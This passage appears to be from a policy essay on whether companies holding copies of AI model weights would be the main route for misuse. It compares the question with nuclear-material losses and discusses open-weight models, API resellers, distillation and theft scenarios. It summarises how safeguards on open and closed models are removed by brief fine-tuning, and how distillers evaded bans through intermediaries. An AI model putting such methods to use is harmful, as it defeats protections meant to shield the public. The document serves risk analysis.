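The Soviet Union, which got the bomb second, guarded its material very tightly in those years. American records were so poor that the US government later listed 3.2 tonnes of highly enriched uranium as unaccounted for, in addition to the missing plutonium. A veteran of American nuclear security told Bunn that the only reason the country had not lost a weapon before 1973 was that "no one ever tried to take one".

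The suspected theft for Israel from the Nuclear Materials and Equipment Corporation (NUMEC) plant in Apollo, Pennsylvania, happened under these conditions. In 1965 another company, Nuclear Fuel Services, also could not account for a large amount of material at its plant in Tennessee. The Commission then tightened its accounting rules and asked Los Alamos to develop better ways to measure material. In 1967 its advisers warned that terrorists might make a crude bomb, which Bunn believes was the first such warning in an American government report.

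So arriving late is a poor predictor of weak security. But the Apollo, Tennessee and West Valley plants belonged to private companies, which lawfully held the material while the government ran the weapons programme. These companies were in effect secondary holders, and their cases support the narrower worry that an owner who passes something dangerous to others may not check how they keep it.

The Commission had counted on the material's value to keep companies careful, but critics pointed out that the theft of enough HEU for a bomb would do harm to society far exceeding the material's price. The incentive to be careful is even weaker for model weights, because a customer whose copy leaks can keep using it, whereas a company that lost uranium had less of it left.

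NUMEC is less useful as evidence about terrorists because the suspected recipient was a state. It also shows a limit of staff screening, since the people Bunn suspects were in charge.

### Open models, resold logins and distillation

Several companies publish the weights of models that are only months behind the best closed ones, whereas nobody makes highly enriched uranium publicly available. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, compares the hacking ability of open-weight and closed models. In mid-2026 the Chinese open-weight models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro did about as well as closed models released four to seven months before them. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months.

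CAISI, the American government's AI testing body, reached a similar result. It judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model for hacking when it came out, and that it roughly matched Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released in February 2026. GLM-5.2 was still well below the strongest closed American models.

How far open models lag depends on the test. The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* explains that AISI used 70 separate tasks and a simulated company network called The Last Ones. Breaking into the network takes 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. On the network, GLM-5.2 only matched Claude Opus 4.5, a model three months older than the one it matched in the American tests. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse. Long attacks are closer to what a criminal wants than separate tasks are, so the shorter estimates of the lag probably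 make open models look better than they are.

The safeguards on an open model are a minor obstacle. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites an AISI finding that someone can remove them in minutes with a few dozen training examples. It also cites a 2024 experiment in which researchers weakened the safeguards of a closed OpenAI model through the company's own retraining service, using ten examples, for less than 20 cents. A developer can at least inspect what customers upload to such a service and close their accounts.

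Hosted models are the other easy source. In *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, Martin (2026) reported the NCSC's assessment that the attackers it had seen since September used ready-made software that lets AI agents carry out an intrusion. They paired it with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". These resellers sell access to someone else's hosted model, often through accounts that hide the customer's identity. One of the programs, Artex, was reportedly used in a break-in at the European Commission, and the FBI warned that criminals and state-backed groups were using it.

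The NCSC didn't say how many attackers used open models and how many used resellers. Developers can investigate only those who used resellers, because someone running an open model on his own machine leaves them no records. But the agency did not list stolen weights among the attackers' tools, and it found that none of the weaknesses they exploited was new. This is the best available evidence on what ordinary attackers use, and it counts heavily against the idea that they depend on careless holders.

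Distillation connects the two sources, because a company can question a hosted model, train its own model on the answers and publish the result. In September 2026, NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens from American models since late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. The agencies said the companies got around regional bans through a grey market of intermediaries called "transfer stations", shared premium subscriptions among teams of developers, and switched routes automatically when an American company blocked one.

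According to the agencies, Moonshot took a significant amount of data from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Because K3 is an open-weight model, anyone can now download a model trained partly on that data, even though no holder of Claude's weights leaked them. HEU has no equivalent route, because a physical material cannot be reproduced from answers to questions.

It is less certain how much these models owe to distillation. The agencies call it the core of the companies' strategy, but they infer this from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns. They also say DeepSeek collected data for its R1 and V3 models between late 2024 and mid-2025, yet their list of sources includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025. Either the period is wrong or the list covers later versions of DeepSeek's models.

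Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports an earlier warning from the White House official Michael Kratsios that distilled models "appear to match" American ones at a fraction of the cost. The British and American tests suggest that distilled models come close to American ones at hacking but don't match them. The agencies want developers to share intelligence and to subtly change the answers they give suspected distillers. Uren doubted in *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks* (2026) that the government's plans would frighten Chinese laboratories.

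| Route | What the user gets | Main obstacle | Public evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-weight model, distilled or not | A model some months behind, with no monitoring | Hardware | Attackers are using them |
| Own or resold account | A recent model, with filters | Filters, records and bans | Attackers are using them |
| Weights from a secondary holder | A closed model that the user can strip of safeguards | Someone has to leak or steal them | Two leaks by early 2024, neither of a closely guarded model |
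| Weights from the developer | The same, possibly before release | The developer's own security | No confirmed theft |

### What the newest models would add

If open models were always about five months behind and progress were smooth, stolen weights would give a criminal only a small advantage. But progress in 2026 was not smooth. On 1 December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that both OpenAI models took over Zero Energy, the institute's hardest simulated company network, in every completed run, while OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Unlike The Last Ones, Zero Energy has strong security controls and no weaknesses planted by the testers.

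Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs. The fastest took 5 hours 18 minutes and used about $50 of computing. Twelve successes are statistically compatible with a true success rate as low as 78 percent, which would still be alarming. However, no security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave the model a head start. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) reports that the NCSC still told organisations to reassess their resilience immediately.

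Tests by the security company Irregular suggest a big but less complete improvement. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compares the model with GPT-5.6 Sol on attacks against real software and hardware. The success rate rose from 14 to 63 percent on easy challenges, from 15 to 30 percent on medium ones and from 17 to 39 percent on hard ones. Neither model solved a challenge in the top category.

AISI switched off the safeguards for its test. Customers of the public service would not get the same performance, but someone who stole the weights might, because they could retrain the model to stop refusing. Futurum Group says that Anthropic and Google keep the most cyber-capable configurations of their recent models behind separate access tiers. A stolen copy has a greater advantage over a resold login when these restrictions work well.

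This advantage would be temporary. If open models stayed four to seven months behind, one as capable as GPT-6.2 Astra should appear by about July 2027, though matching it on long attacks may take longer. RAND budgets several months for one operation by a criminal group, so a group that started when a model came out might finish shortly before it could have downloaded an equally capable open model. It would do better to break into a cloud provider and wait there for the next model. A customer with a single old copy is a much less useful target, even if it guards the file badly.

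The costs support the same conclusion. Renting the cheapest machine for a model the size of Kimi K3 would cost about $111,000 for four months or $195,000 for seven. An open model of that size needs the same machine, so using stolen weights adds only the cost of the theft, for which RAND assumes a budget of up to a million dollars. Stealing is worthwhile only if the last few months of progress earn the thief more than the theft costs. If somebody else has already leaked the file, the extra cost is close to zero.

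### Criminals

Most criminals don't need the newest model. The NCSC thought that good security practice would have prevented nearly all the attacks it had seen, so attackers were still finding plenty of badly protected victims. Someone who can already break into many companies with a free model has little reason to spend months stealing a better one.

A few criminal groups might want frontier weights. A gang that wants to rob a well-defended bank could benefit from a model that breaks into hardened networks, and may not trust a hosted service that keeps records. Another gang might steal weights without meaning to run them, and demand money from the developer for not publishing them. Ransomware groups regularly do this with company files, and publish the files when the victim refuses to pay. No public case involves frontier weights, but the plan would suit criminals who are good at intrusion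 and know nothing about running AI models. If the developer refused to pay and the gang published the weights, anyone could get them.

A weak secondary holder would be an obvious target for this kind of theft. The gang could use one file to threaten both the customer and the developer, and the customer might pay to hide the leak from the developer.

### Terrorists

Terrorist groups are less likely than criminal gangs to have skilled hackers, so they are less likely to steal weights themselves and would benefit more if someone else published them. Aum Shinrikyo apparently never met the Russian thieves who had uranium to sell, but a similar group could download weights from a public website without meeting anyone.

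The harm people fear most from such a group is biological. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) report that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. Those test results are weak evidence that the models would help, and a group would still need materials and a laboratory. But the added safeguards show that developers think their filters reduce this risk, and a leaked copy would lack the filters that run outside the model.

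Open models limit how much a leak from a weaker holder would matter. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) mentions biological and cyber abilities among the dangers of removing open models' safeguards. Once an open model is good enough to help with a particular pathogen, a stolen model adds little for that purpose, even if it is better at everything else. A leak before that point would bring the danger forward by some months. Those months could still be valuable if governments were using them to prepare.

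AISI's figure of four to seven months is for cyber tasks, though, and the gap in biology may be different. If a hosted model refuses to discuss dangerous biology, a distiller can't learn much about it from the model's answers, and a company that publishes weights could leave the most dangerous material out of its training data. If most publishers did so, closed models might keep a lead of years in biology. Leaked weights would then matter much more to a terrorist than to a fraudster.

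A terrorist could still try to misuse a hosted model, perhaps by getting a job like the ones held by contractors who had access to Claude without its biological filters. Hosted access leaves a record, which should deter a careful plotter, but he might not know which filters and logging systems were working.

### A state that steals weights and loses them

Some states could probably steal weights from the developers directly, since neither OpenAI nor Anthropic is thought to be secure against them. A state therefore needs a weak holder less than a criminal gang does. If states turn out to be the main thieves, the difference in security between developers and their customers will matter less.

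A state would usually want to keep stolen weights to itself. But it would then be another holder, with its own careless staff and contractors, and the developer could not inspect it or even know that it had a copy. Even the US National Security Agency, one of the best-funded security organisations in the world, appears to have lost hacking tools in a similar way. In April 2017 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published a collection that most analysts trace to the agency, and within a month the WannaCry ransomware was using one of the tools to spread around the world.

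A state might also publish stolen weights on purpose, to destroy an American company's commercial lead. Lieber and Press's argument against giving terrorists a bomb applies only weakly here. A leader who did that would expect retaliation for a nuclear attack, but uploading a file anonymously is easier to deny and much less likely to start a war. But the state would lose its own advantage and give the model to its enemies, including any terrorists at home. Chinese companies already put pressure on American ones by publishing cheap models, which is safer than releasing stolen weights. An accidental leak therefore looks more likely than a deliberate one, though there is no public case of either.

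Such a leak would also be hard to attribute to a single route. If a state took the weights from a customer's server and then lost them, both the customer and the state would have been part of the route. Investigators who found only the final upload would probably never learn about the customer.

### When the claim would hold

Weaker holders would be the main route only if most leaked weights came from them and most serious misuse relied on leaked weights. If leaks from every source are equally useful to attackers, weaker holders' share of serious misuse is the product of those two shares. If they caused 90 percent of leaks, another invented figure, leaked weights would have to account for about 56 percent of serious misuse before weaker holders were behind half of it. The NCSC's account suggests that the share of ordinary cybercrime relying on leaked weights in late 2026 is close to zero.

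Weak holders' share would rise if open models fell further behind, or if developers became much better at catching resold accounts. Either change would probably reduce total misuse, so a growing share could mean that the other routes were closing. It would be bad news if the share grew because developers had given dozens of customers copies of the weights without sealed hardware.

Gomes argues that restricting open models would partly defeat itself by pushing people towards channels nobody can monitor. He cites a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of AI chips past American export controls, and a survey in which 69 percent of organisations knew or suspected that staff were using banned AI tools. These examples show that companies and employees evade restrictions when they want something badly enough, but not that a terrorist could find an equally capable model elsewhere. Still,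 some people denied open models might turn to leaked copies of closed ones, and the more people wanted such copies for harmless work, the easier they would be for anyone to find.

The claim that weaker holders would be the main route is most plausible for a biological ability that closed models have, but that filters block on hosted services and publishers of open models leave out. It would also require many secondary holders with copies that an employee can read. That condition did not appear to hold by late 2026. Google encrypts the Gemini weights it installs at customers' sites, and the most capable closed models seem to be held mainly by a few cloud companies.
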